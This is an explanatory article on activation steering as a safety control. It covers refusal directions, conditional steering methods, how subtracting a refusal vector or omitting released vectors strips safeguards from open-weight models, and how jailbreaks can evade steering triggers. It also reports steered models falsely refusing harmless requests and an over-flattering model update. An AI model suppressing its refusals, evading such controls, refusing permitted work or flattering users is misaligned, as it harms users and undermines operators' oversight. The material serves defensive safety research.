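# Activation steering as a safety control and as a means of misuse

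## How activation steering works, and who can use it

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs. A program adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal calculations, which makes its answers more formal, more cheerful or more reluctant, for example. Steering involves no retraining, so the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, stay the same.

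The technique matters for AI safety because it can strengthen refusal, among other behaviours. A steered model can decline harmful requests that it would otherwise have answered. Applied with the opposite sign, the same operation weakens refusal, and anyone with a copy of the weights can do this.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer does some arithmetic on the list, drawing also on the lists of earlier tokens, and adds its result back in:

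new list = old list + what the layer computed

After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

These lists of numbers are the model's activations. The running list that each layer reads from and adds to is called the residual stream. It holds 768 numbers per token in the small version of GPT-2 used in early steering research, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwriting it, anything an outside program adds at one layer remains there for later layers to read, unless one of them cancels it.

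A list of 4,096 numbers can be treated as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Many traits of text seem to correspond to directions in that space, so moving the point one way makes the output happier and moving it the opposite way makes it sadder. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with other ways of adapting a model and relies only on a weak form of the hypothesis, in which the structure is roughly linear and stable enough that moving the point has a predictable result. Not every trait meets these conditions. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight concepts on three models that produce both text and images, and found that emotion steered well but left-versus-right failed in most settings.

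### The steering formula

The basic operation fits on one line:

**h′ = h + αv**

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and α is a number that sets the strength and sign of the steering. The next layer receives h′ instead of h.

To find v, a researcher collects two sets of texts that differ in the trait of interest, runs both through the model, averages each set's activations at the chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other. For each concept, Zeng and colleagues used 100 pairs of short sentences that were alike except for one attribute ("a person is happy", "a person is sad"). Each pair also differs in accidental ways, but these differences tend to cancel out over many pairs. The team then scaled v to a length of one, so that α alone sets the size of the change to the activations.

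As an invented example, suppose a model's activation for each token has only two numbers, and the trait is formal tone. Two formal sentences give the activations (5, 3) and (3, 3), which average to (4, 3). Colloquial versions of the same sentences give (1, 0) and (1, −2), which average to (1, −1). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing by this length gives the scaled vector v, (0.6, 0.8). The model is partway through writing an email, and its activation h is (2, 1).

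| α | h′ = h + αv | Position along v | Position at right angles to v |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | (−1, −3) | −3 | −1 |
| 0 | (2, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| +5 | (5, 5) | 7 | −1 |

A positive α moves the activation towards formal text and a negative α moves it towards colloquial text. The last column shows that nothing else about the activation changes at this layer. Formal sentences average 4.8 on the same scale and colloquial ones −0.2, and both steered activations, at 7 and −3, fall outside the sample's range. This is one plausible reason strong steering damages a model's writing.

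Zeng and colleagues ran the full-sized version of this experiment on UniAR, an eight-billion-parameter model. Asked for an email inviting a friend to dinner, the model opened with "Hey" at α = −16 and "Dear" at α = +16. Over twenty messages to a friend, the vector reduced the number of contractions from 49 to 0. It had little effect on a prompt about a bowl of fruit, where tone hardly matters. At high strength, it also changed content, and an apology for a noisy party came to include the claim that "the noise was not my fault". The team had built the vector from tone alone, so anyone who plans to use steering as a safety control should expect it to have unintended effects.

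Stronger steering also makes text less fluent. Across the concepts in that study, the trait showed most clearly at a strength where fluency had already dropped to about three quarters of its normal level, and beyond that point fluency collapsed. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, found the same trade-off when steering Llama 3.1 8B towards seven kinds of question. As the steering strength α increased, the model first produced more questions of the intended kind, then worse-formed ones.

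The effect of steering also depends on the choice of layer and the text the model is processing. Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* that the same vector can have different effects, because the remaining layers process it together with everything else in the activation. Builders therefore tune the layer and α by trial and error for each model.

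### Where the method came from

The papers in this part studied models that have long been surpassed, but the method they developed is still in use.

Ostermann and colleagues trace the idea to image generators of the 2010s, in which a shift along one internal direction could change the expression on a face. The term "steering vector" comes from *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), where it had a narrower meaning. For each sentence, an optimisation procedure searched for a vector that would make GPT-2, with its weights frozen, produce exactly that sentence. Subramani, who worked on that paper, also traces the subtraction of averages to it in the retrospective *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026). The team averaged the vectors for positive and for negative Yelp reviews and used the difference to flip the sentiment of a sentence. The output did not change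 smoothly with strength. "The desserts were very bland" stayed the same at strengths of 0.5 and 1.0, then changed to "very tasty" at 1.5. In the other direction, a strong enough push produced "taste is bitter taste is bitter".

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) dropped the optimisation. It ran a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", through the model, subtracted one set of activations from the other and added the result to the activations in later runs. This took little compute but did not work consistently across behaviours. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) aimed to fix this by averaging over hundreds of pairs. It also moved to chat models that had already been through safety training.

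Their results varied by behavior, and later work has repeatedly found the same unevenness. For corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction from people, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering. Adding the vector raised this to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.45. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, the average probability was 0.63 without steering, and adding the vector lowered it to 0.60 when it should have raised it.

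### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that refusal in 13 open chat models depended largely on one direction in the residual stream. Requests that a model refuses differ from requests that it answers along this "refusal direction", which could be used to induce or suppress refusal.

Later work has complicated the picture. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by a different method and found several that work independently of one another, along with whole cones of directions that all control refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, divided refusals by their grounds. A model may decline because a request is dangerous, but also because it lacks a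 capability or because the question is missing information. Across 11 such categories the team found distinct directions, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. (Cosine similarity measures how nearly two directions coincide: 1 means that they are the same and 0 that they are at right angles.)

When Joad and colleagues added any one of the 11 directions, the model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in nearly the same proportion each time. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, such as by citing a policy, asking for missing details or deflecting, so the directions did not give a builder 11 separate controls. The 2024 finding therefore describes fairly well what steering can do, but less well how a model represents refusal. A builder cannot avoid false refusals just by picking a better refusal vector. This is the argument for conditional steering,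 which applies the push only to requests of a chosen kind.

### Steering, weight edits and fine-tuning

Two other interventions can produce similar behaviour, and discussions of steering often conflate all three. In a weight edit, someone makes a one-time, calculated change to the stored weights and saves the result. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on examples.

| Intervention | What it changes | Does it travel with the weights? | How to undo it |
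|---|---|---|---|
| Steering at run time | Activations, on each run | No, the code is separate | Switch the code off |
| Weight edit | Selected weights, once | Yes | Restore a saved copy, or edit again |
| Fine-tuning | Weights, through more training | Yes | Restore a saved copy, or train again |

The three are closely related mathematically. A layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and then adds a fixed list of numbers, the bias. *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats all such interventions as changes to these two parts, where steering amounts to changing only the bias and ordinary fine-tuning can change both. An effect first produced by steering can therefore be trained into the weights. Lu and colleagues did this by steering a frozen copy of a reasoning model towards the patterns of its own successful attempts at mathematics problems, then training a second copy to imitate the first.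 The trained copy needed no steering when it ran, and on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B average accuracy over four mathematics tests rose from 67.6% to 71.9%.

The practical differences are larger. An operator can turn runtime steering up, down or off between requests. Steering also takes little compute to set up. In 2023, Panickssery and colleagues made a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while a small fine-tuning run took ten minutes on two.

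Fine-tuning can weaken a steering effect built into a model's weights while leaving the edit itself almost intact. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built steering effects into the weights of five models and then fine-tuned them in ordinary ways, with no intent to attack or repair anything. One effect, the suppression of refusal, lost 69% of its strength on average under supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, but only 2% under a method that trains on human preferences. On average, fine-tuning had reversed only 0.4% of the edit, so the behaviour had come back by some other route through the network. A reviewer who finds an edit intact in the weights therefore learns little about how the model now behaves, and Glass and colleagues advise testing the model again after any later training.

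### Whom a steering control binds

A hosted model runs on its operator's servers, and users only send and receive text. The operator's software runs the model layer by layer and can add a steering vector at one of those layers, such as layer 16, for any request the operator chooses. Users cannot remove the vector because they have no access to the activations. They can still try a jailbreak, a prompt written to get an answer that the model would normally refuse, and it may succeed.

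Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and whoever does so also supplies the software that runs it. A steering vector is a list of numbers separate from the weights, and a few lines of code add it at the right place in the model. The developer can publish the vector and the code alongside the model and recommend their use. A careful company may well follow that advice, but someone who wants harmful answers will leave them out, which requires neither skill in interpretability nor an attack on the model.

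Users who have a model's weights can disable runtime steering, as they can any safeguard outside the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes external filters as valuable to release alongside a model but trivial for its users to disable, as does *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Casper and colleagues therefore leave output filters off their list of safeguards specific to open-weight models, and runtime steering does not belong on it for the same reason.

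Anyone who downloads the weights can omit the operator's vector. They can also steer the model themselves by adding or subtracting a vector, since steering requires only access to the activations, or they can edit and fine-tune the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. It adds that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove them, and that the concern is with highly motivated users. The same access also helps research. Outsiders could run the experiments on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models described above because they could read and change the activations.

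The difference in control between hosted and open-weight models grows after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the host of a model can do then, including monitoring use, revoking a user's access, updating safeguards and withdrawing the model. The developer can do none of these for downloaded copies. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering. It could not do the same for downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month. The developer of an open-weight model also might not learn that something had gone wrong, because there is no central point from which to monitor how people use the copies (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management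 Framework*, 2026). Developers can look for indirect signs, such as patterns of abuse on comparable hosted systems, but these do not fully replace direct monitoring.

If a steering vector turns out to be faulty, the operator of a hosted model can replace it for everyone the same day, but a developer who released it with open weights can only publish a new one and hope that people adopt it.

Some arrangements fall between the two. A company that downloads an open-weight model and offers it through its own servers can apply steering that its customers can't remove, though they can still download the model themselves. A hosted model can also be more exposed if its operator sells fine-tuning as a service, because users can then change the weights without seeing them. Casper and colleagues note that several of the studies showing how fine-tuning defeats safeguards used this kind of access.

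## Designing a steering control for harmful requests

An operator who runs a model on its own servers can already make it decline harmful requests by writing an instruction into the prompt or fine-tuning the model on examples of refusals. A steering control is useful only if it adds something to these methods. If the operator decides that it does, they must then choose which requests will trigger the steering vector and how the model should answer them.

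Most of the experiments below used models with one to nine billion parameters. AI companies usually host far larger models, so the results show more reliably what can go wrong than how a large model would score.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a large benchmark because researchers had no way to compare the many steering methods directly. On two Gemma 2 models, a written instruction steered the output better than any other method, and fine-tuning came second. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits an activation into thousands of features, only a few of them active at once. Many of these features match concepts a person would recognise. Sparse autoencoders are attractive because a builder can pick a feature by its meaning, but they did poorly on the benchmark, and simpler methods beat them.

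Morise got a different ranking on the question-writing task. Steering with vectors built from sparse-autoencoder features beat a written instruction on five of the seven kinds of question on Gemma 2 9B. The comparison gives steering an advantage, because Morise reported each vector at its best strength, chosen after scoring all the strengths, while the instruction had no strength to adjust. Both studies measured what a model writes about and how it writes, not whether it refuses.

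The safety evidence is more favorable to sparse autoencoders. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes steering the features behind refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The steered model resisted more jailbreaks, including some that unfold over several turns, but its scores on general benchmarks fell. CC-Delta, a method from Apple, selects features more carefully by comparing the same harmful request with and without the jailbreak text around it and keeping the features that differ reliably. It then shifts those features while the model runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* reports tests on four models and twelve jailbreak attacks. CC-Delta clearly beat an ordinary shift in activation space on all four models, particularly on attacks unlike those used to build it.

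It may not even be necessary to train anything. A neuron inside one of a model's layers adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is:

contribution = (neuron's activity) × (its fixed vector)

A neuron is therefore a kind of steering vector that the model turns up or down according to the text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published in November 2026 through Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) took these vectors from open-weight models and used them for steering. They chose neurons by looking at the passages that activate them most and at what they contribute to the output, sometimes leaving the search to a Claude agent. The neurons steered about as well as trained methods. They usually recognised harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than keyword search.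 An operator with no labelled data could start by steering with neurons, but would probably want a trained detector to trigger the steering.

Steering still has to outperform a written instruction, which takes minutes to write. The operator can compare the two by running the same jailbreaks against both models. Steering is easier to justify when the operator wants to vary the strength of the control from one request to the next, or expects users to argue with the instruction, since typing "ignore your instructions" sometimes works against a written instruction but cannot switch off a vector.

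If the operator has the compute to run a model twice, another alternative to steering is to detect a bad answer and then have a model rewrite it. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, propose a steering method that works in a single pass, but they accept that detecting and rewriting may give better replies.

### Why constant steering causes false refusals

The basic formula, h′ = h + αv, adds the same vector to every request's activation. Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation's position along the refusal direction is above 5. Adding 3 to that position for every request then has the same effect as lowering the limit to 2.

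| Request | Position | After a push of 3 | After a push of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, asked plainly | 6 | 9, refused | 12, refused |
| Harmful, inside a jailbreak | 3 | 6, refused | 9, refused |
| "How do I kill a Python process?" | 4 | 7, refused | 10, refused |
| A soup recipe | 0 | 3, answered | 6, refused |

In this example, no steering strength makes the model refuse the jailbreak but still answer the Python question, because the Python question starts out closer to the limit. XSTest, a standard test for false refusals, uses harmless questions like this one that sound dangerous.

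Real models fail on much easier cases. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2025) kept a refusal vector switched on in Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B and asked the model to name two countries that use the euro. The model replied that it could not provide the information. Across seven models, the constant vector increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

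### Conditional steering

Lee and colleagues add a second vector to deal with this. Their method, Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), keeps the refusal vector v and adds a condition vector c, a direction along which the chosen kind of request differs from other requests. The formula becomes:

**h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · αv**

Here proj_c h is the part of the activation that lies along c, and sim is the cosine similarity between that part and the whole activation. The function f equals 1 when the similarity passes a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, so the steering is applied either at full strength or not at all.

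If c = (1, 0), the threshold θ is 0.5 and the activation is (3, 4), then the part of the activation along c is (3, 0). The cosine similarity between (3, 4) and (3, 0) is 9 / (5 × 3) = 0.6, which is above the threshold, so the control adds the refusal vector. For an activation of (1, 4), the similarity is about 0.24, so the control leaves it unchanged. Once the control starts adding the vector, it continues for the rest of the reply.

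To find the condition vector for harmful requests, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 in each of 45 categories, and paired each with an ordinary instruction from Alpaca, a public collection. They then searched for the combination of layer, threshold and direction of comparison (above or below the threshold) that best separated the two groups. Most of their experiments take less than an hour to reproduce. An operator can also combine conditions into rules, such as refusing a request if it matches adult content or social stereotypes, or reverse the comparison to refuse everything that is not about legal advice.

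With CAST, all seven models refused more of the 450 harmful test requests, and their refusals of 500 harmless requests changed little. Those harmless requests had not been used to set the switch, but they came from the same dataset, Alpaca, as examples that had.

Two later teams ran CAST on Llama 3.1 8B, with results that are hard to reconcile. The difference is starkest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

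| Who ran CAST | AdvBench requests refused | GSM8K without CAST | GSM8K with CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar (2025), in *Guiding Giants* | 95.7% | 77.6% | 75.4% |
| Kwon and colleagues | 97.9% | 74.6% | 0.4% |

Both versions refused nearly all the plainly worded harmful requests in AdvBench, so either team could have concluded from that figure that its control was working. Kwon and colleagues traced their collapse to the threshold their search had chosen. It separated harmful requests from harmless ones in the calibration data, but many mathematics problems fell on the harmful side. In the same team's tests on Qwen2.5 7B, CAST lowered the GSM8K score from 82.9% to 1.1%.

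The disagreement most likely arose because the two teams' thresholds differed. This is worrying because the switch acts fully or not at all, so a small calibration error can completely remove some ability. Before deployment, an operator should count how often the switch turns on across the harmless traffic they expect, including mathematics, code and other languages, and not only on chat instructions like those in Alpaca.

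### Letting a small network set the strength

Hegazy and colleagues replace the switch with a small trained network, the controller. It reads the activations from the last third of the model's layers at the end of the prompt, about 41,000 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B, and produces a strength s for the whole request and a weight w between 0 and 1 for each layer. The change at layer l is:

**h′ₗ = hₗ + s · wₗ · α · d**

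The refusal direction d and the overall scale α stay fixed. Training pushes the score s towards 1 on harmful prompts and towards 0 on harmless ones. With α = 2 and a layer weight of 0.5, a request that scores s = 0.9 gets a push of 0.9 at that layer, and one that scores 0.05 gets a push of 0.05. A request that is not clearly harmful or harmless can get any push in between.

With the controller, Llama 3.1 8B refused 93.0% of toxic requests from real conversations (the ToxicChat set), up from 32.0%, and 78.9% of jailbreak prompts collected from the internet, up from 12.2%. With CAST, it refused 46.0% and 63.9% in the same tests. The controller also raised Mistral 7B's refusals of AdvBench requests from 10.2% to 98.2%.

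Steering reduced Llama's abilities only slightly. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, fell from 63.0% to 60.8%, and GSM8K fell by half a point. Mistral lost more, falling from 69.8% to 65.4% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Judges comparing general answers from the steered and unsteered models preferred each about half the time. These tests all measure general helpfulness, so a controller could pass them while refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. An operator would also need a test for those refusals, such as XSTest.

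The network outputs both s and the layer weights, but the training target covers only s. The weights average 0.509, which is close to what an untrained output would produce. Yet when Hegazy and colleagues fixed every weight at 0.5, refusals on ToxicChat dropped from 93.0% to 71.8%. They take this as evidence that the network learns useful layer patterns indirectly. That may be right, but anyone who builds such a controller should repeat the comparison before relying on the explanation.

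### A one-sided gate

For models that accept images and video, unsafe images are harder to collect for training than unsafe text. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) therefore tested a refusal direction derived from text alone on images. At first it worked badly, because the activations for safe and unsafe images alike pointed along the refusal direction, apparently just because the inputs were images. Steering one layer of Gemma 3 made it refuse to caption 96.4% of safe images.

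Their remedy was to feed the model randomly coloured images with no content, average the activations, and subtract this average from the activation of each real image. After this centring, unsafe pictures leaned towards refusal and safe ones away from it. The method, MARS, then applies a gate:

**h′ = h + α · max(0, ⟨h_c, d⟩) · d**

The angle brackets give the position of the centred activation h_c along the unit-length refusal direction d. If this position is negative, the maximum is 0 and the control does nothing.

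With d = (1, 0) and α = 1, a centred activation of (3, 1) has position 3, so the gate adds (3, 0), giving (6, 1). An activation of (−2, 1) has position −2, so the gate leaves it unchanged. Without the maximum, the formula would move it to (−4, 1), even though that input needed no steering.

MARS adjusts α for each activation instead of keeping it at 1. It measures the distance from the activation to the average for answered requests and to the average for refused ones, and makes the push as long as the shorter distance. This is meant to keep the result within the range of activations the model has already produced. Suppose the answered average is (−2, 0) and the refused average is (5, 1). The activation (3, 1) is 2 away from the refused average, so it moves by 2 and lands on (5, 1).

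An activation of (0.1, 1) is barely on the refusal side, yet this rule moves it further than the activation that was clearly closer to refusal. It moves by 2.33, the distance to its nearest reference point, the answered average. The gate leaves activations on the safe side unchanged but doesn't reduce the push for doubtful cases, which may explain some of the false refusals below.

The table gives refusal rates and scores without and with MARS. The captioning test used 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images. HADES combines harmful instructions with images that carry jailbreak text, and MMMU tests college-level knowledge and reasoning about images.

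| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | HADES jailbreaks refused | MMMU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | 17.9% → 59.2% | 39.8% → 39.8% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 17.2% → 95.8% | 50.1% → 50.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 16.7% → 88.3% | 51.3% → 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 62.0% → 98.3% | 50.8% → 50.8% |
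| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 65.3% → 99.5% | 50.8% → 38.2% |

The gains are large for a method built without unsafe images, and they carried over to video on some models. Given an unsafe video with an innocent-sounding prompt, Qwen3-VL refused 88.2% of the time, up from 28.8%, but InternVL's refusal rate rose only from 4.7% to 11.9%.

Two of the side effects of steering would trouble an operator. InternVL refused to caption one in ten harmless pictures, and Qwen3.5 lost a quarter of its MMMU score. Qwen3.5 also had the fewest false refusals on captions of the five models, so an operator who checked only that measure would have picked it as the safest to steer.

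D'Incà and colleagues also removed the parts of the method one at a time. Centring prevented most of the false refusals, as Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images without it. The one-sided gate had a smaller effect. Removing it hardly changed false refusals and lowered accuracy on a harder version of MMMU by half a point to two points on the three models tested.

The refusal figures should also be read with caution, because the team counted any reply containing a stock phrase such as "I am sorry" as a refusal. On HADES, 88.3% of InternVL's steered replies contained such a phrase, but a separate safety model rated only 79.8% of the replies safe. At least 8.5% of the replies therefore contained a refusal phrase but were rated unsafe. The safety model may have made mistakes, or InternVL may have apologised and then complied.

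### Steering that vanishes on ordinary requests

AlphaSteer, which Sheng and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, needs no separate trigger. It multiplies the activation by two tables of numbers and adds the result:

**h′ = h + λΔPh**

The table P removes from an activation every component that ordinary requests use, so Ph is close to zero for any ordinary request. The remaining components make up the null space. The table Δ is fitted to harmful requests so that ΔPh is close to the refusal vector for them. The number λ sets the overall strength.

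Suppose, for example, that ordinary activations always have 0 as their first number, such as (0, 3) or (0, −1), and that a harmful request gives (2, 3). P keeps the first number and erases the second. If the refusal vector is (4, 0), then Δ has to double P's output. With λ = 1, the harmful activation becomes (2, 3) + (4, 0) = (6, 3), and (0, 3) does not change. A borderline activation of (0.1, 3) moves by only 0.2. Because the push grows with the evidence of harm, a small error in calibration causes a small error in behaviour, and a total collapse like the one CAST suffered on mathematics is less likely.

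In practice, activations on ordinary text have at least some component along nearly every direction. The designer therefore has to choose directions where that component is very small, which makes the push on an ordinary request close to zero but not exactly zero. The protection also covers only requests that resemble the ordinary sample, so if that sample contains no mathematics, the formula does not protect mathematical requests.

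The same property limits the defence, because a jailbreak that makes a harmful request look ordinary inside the model also shrinks the push, whatever the value of λ. Kwon and colleagues describe AlphaSteer as a way to reduce the trade-off between safety and usefulness. The mathematics supports that for familiar requests but gives no guarantee against disguised ones.

### What the model should do instead of answering

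Most steering controls aim for a refusal, and the refusals are often curt. Llama 3.1 8B tends to reply "I can't answer that" and stop. This may be the right answer to someone planning an attack, but it is a poor one for a frightened person who asks about poisons, and it gives legitimate users no idea what they could ask instead.

ALTSTEER, the method that Kwon and colleagues propose, tries to get the model to refuse, explain why and suggest something safe. It uses a refusal vector and a second vector that points from one-line refusals towards refusals with an explanation and an alternative. Any overlap with the refusal vector is subtracted from the second vector, so the two can vary separately. Their strengths change as the reply grows. At token i of a maximum of 512, the settings for Llama were:

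refusal strength = 1.5 × (1 − √(i/512))

alternative strength = 1.0 × (1 + √(i/512))

The refusal push starts at a strength of 1.5, falls to 0.75 by token 128, and reaches 0 at token 512. Over the same span, the push toward an alternative rises from 1.0 to 1.5 and then to 2.0. The model should therefore open with a refusal and move on to something more useful.

Kwon and colleagues compared ALTSTEER with CAST and two other selective methods, AdaSteer and SafeSwitch, on the same model. AdaSteer adjusts its steering strength according to how far an activation lies along a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. SafeSwitch trains a probe to monitor the model's internal state and turns on refusal control when needed.

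| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTails requests refused | Harmful requests given a safe alternative | Alternatives containing harmful material | XSTest requests answered | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 74.9% | 22.4% | 8.6% | 93.6% | 74.6% |
| CAST | 83.2% | 21.6% | 1.2% | 87.6% | 0.4% |
| AdaSteer | 75.2% | 35.1% | 10.7% | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| SafeSwitch | 88.8% | 30.1% | 2.0% | 78.8% | 73.8% |
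| ALTSTEER | 73.8% | 61.1% | 18.0% | 93.6% | 74.3% |

ALTSTEER gave by far the most safe alternatives, with almost no loss of ability or increase in false refusals. It did not make the model refuse more often. SafeSwitch increased refusals, but as a result the model answered only 78.8% of the harmless XSTest questions.

The unsteered model offered an alternative for 24.5% of harmful requests, and 8.6% of those alternatives leaked harmful material, so about 2 in 100 harmful requests led to a leak. With ALTSTEER, the model offered an alternative for 74.6% of harmful requests, and 18.0% of those alternatives leaked, which raised the total to about 13 in 100. The model has more chances to leak harmful material when it says more. When the team removed the refusal vector and kept only the push towards alternatives, the leakage rate rose to 24.9%, so opening with a refusal does help reduce leakage.

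Whether a kinder and more useful reply is worth some leakage depends on the subject. An operator may well accept the leakage for questions about medication or self-harm, but should not for biological weapons, where a flat refusal is better. It also depends on the base model. Qwen2.5 7B gave safe alternatives to 84.3% of harmful requests without steering and 83.1% with ALTSTEER, which also had slightly more leakage.

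Another approach is to keep the model in its normal state and rely on its ordinary safety training to refuse harmful requests. Some jailbreaks work by drawing a model into a role, such as a criminal mastermind in a story, in which it no longer behaves like an assistant. The "assistant axis" is a direction that tracks how closely a model is acting like its usual assistant self. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues announced a collaboration with Anthropic on this axis in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (January 2026).

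The control that goes with it, activation capping, acts only when the activation leaves its normal range. With a for the axis, scaled to length one, and τ for the edge of the range, the formula is:

**h′ = h + max(0, τ − ⟨h, a⟩) · a**

If a = (1, 0) and τ = 2, an activation of (3, 1) is within the range and does not change. One that has moved to (−1, 1) is returned to (2, 1), the edge of the range. The gate in MARS, by contrast, pushes an activation that already leans towards refusal further in the same direction. Capping never takes an activation beyond the range the operator has chosen, so it should do less damage to the model's writing. But it adds no refusals, so a harmful request that the model would have answered in its usual role gets the same answer as before.

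*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of the same kind. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. An operator can monitor a model's position along that direction as well as steer with it. This is an indirect tool for handling harmful requests. It would be more useful against a model whose character has drifted, for example after fine-tuning, than against a user who asks one dangerous question.

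### Setting the strength and attacking the trigger

Someone must choose the strength in every formula above. Hegazy and colleagues got nearly all of the increase in refusals on ToxicChat with α at 2. Doubling α to 4, the top of the range, raised refusals only from 93.0% to 95.1%, while the share of general answers that judges preferred to the unsteered model's fell from 49.8% to 42.1%.

Even with a smooth curve like this one, tests at a few strengths may not predict the effect at others. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained pairs of vectors that each steer well for one task but, when added together, steer for a third task unrelated to either. Hewitt trained these vectors specifically to have these effects, and a refusal vector made from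 averages may never behave this way. Still, an operator should test the exact strength it plans to use, and test again if it adds a second vector.

The trigger needs testing on a realistic mix of requests. ALTSTEER's trigger averages, over all layers, the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal vector, and steers if the average is above zero. On Llama it caught 76.5% of harmful requests, and 95.9% of the requests that set it off were harmful. The second figure depends on the test mix, in which about 39% of requests were harmful. Together, these figures imply that the trigger went off for roughly 2% of harmless requests. If only one request in a thousand is harmful, as might be true of a general chat service, 100,000 requests would include 100 harmful ones, of which the trigger would catch about 76. It would also go off for about 2,100 harmless requests, though not all of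 those would end in a refusal.

The requests this trigger misses may be the ones that matter most, because it detects whether the model is already inclined to refuse, not whether the request is harmful. A jailbreak that removes that inclination would also disable the control. MARS has the same dependence. Its results on HADES offer some reassurance, because the jailbreaks there got the models to comply but left enough of the refusal signal inside them for steering to amplify. ALTSTEER's main tests can't show whether the same holds for its own trigger, because the unsteered Llama already refused between 75% and 96% of the harmful requests in them.

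All of this evidence comes from attacks that were not designed to evade the control. Lee and colleagues used harmful requests in plain words, Hegazy and colleagues collected jailbreaks written for ordinary models, and HADES is an existing benchmark. A determined user of a steered model would keep rewording a request until something worked. Hegazy and colleagues warn that an attacker could write a harmful prompt with activations the controller would classify as harmless. The controller would then set s near zero and let the answer through.

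An operator can look for such prompts before release by paying people to attack the steered model and recording whether the trigger turned on in each successful attack. If the trigger stayed off, the operator needs better examples to calibrate it. If it turned on and the model answered anyway, the operator has to change the vector, the strength or the layer instead.

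## Testing a steering vector for lost refusals, and repairing it

Operators also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as keeping replies short or in a fixed format. A vector built for one of these purposes can accidentally weaken refusals. Users can exploit this without access to the model's internals, so it affects hosted models as well as downloaded ones.

Testers usually measure lost refusals by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. They use both plainly worded requests and jailbreaks.

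### Harmless vectors that weaken refusals

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) made a vector to get a model to reply in JSON, a text format that programs can read. They ran 400 harmless requests through the model with and without an instruction to use JSON, and averaged the difference in activations. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the vector raised the share of valid JSON replies from 61% to 74%. It also raised the attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, from 0% to 11.5% without a jailbreak.

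The team built a second vector to make models comply more readily with harmless requests. It reduced Llama 3 8B's refusals of these requests from 2% to 0%, but raised the attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%. An operator who tested only harmless requests would have seen the small improvement and missed the rise in successful attacks.

Both vectors also made jailbreaks more effective. One automated attack, which keeps rewording a request in response to the model's answers, succeeded 77% of the time against the unsteered Llama 2. Its success rate rose to 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the other.

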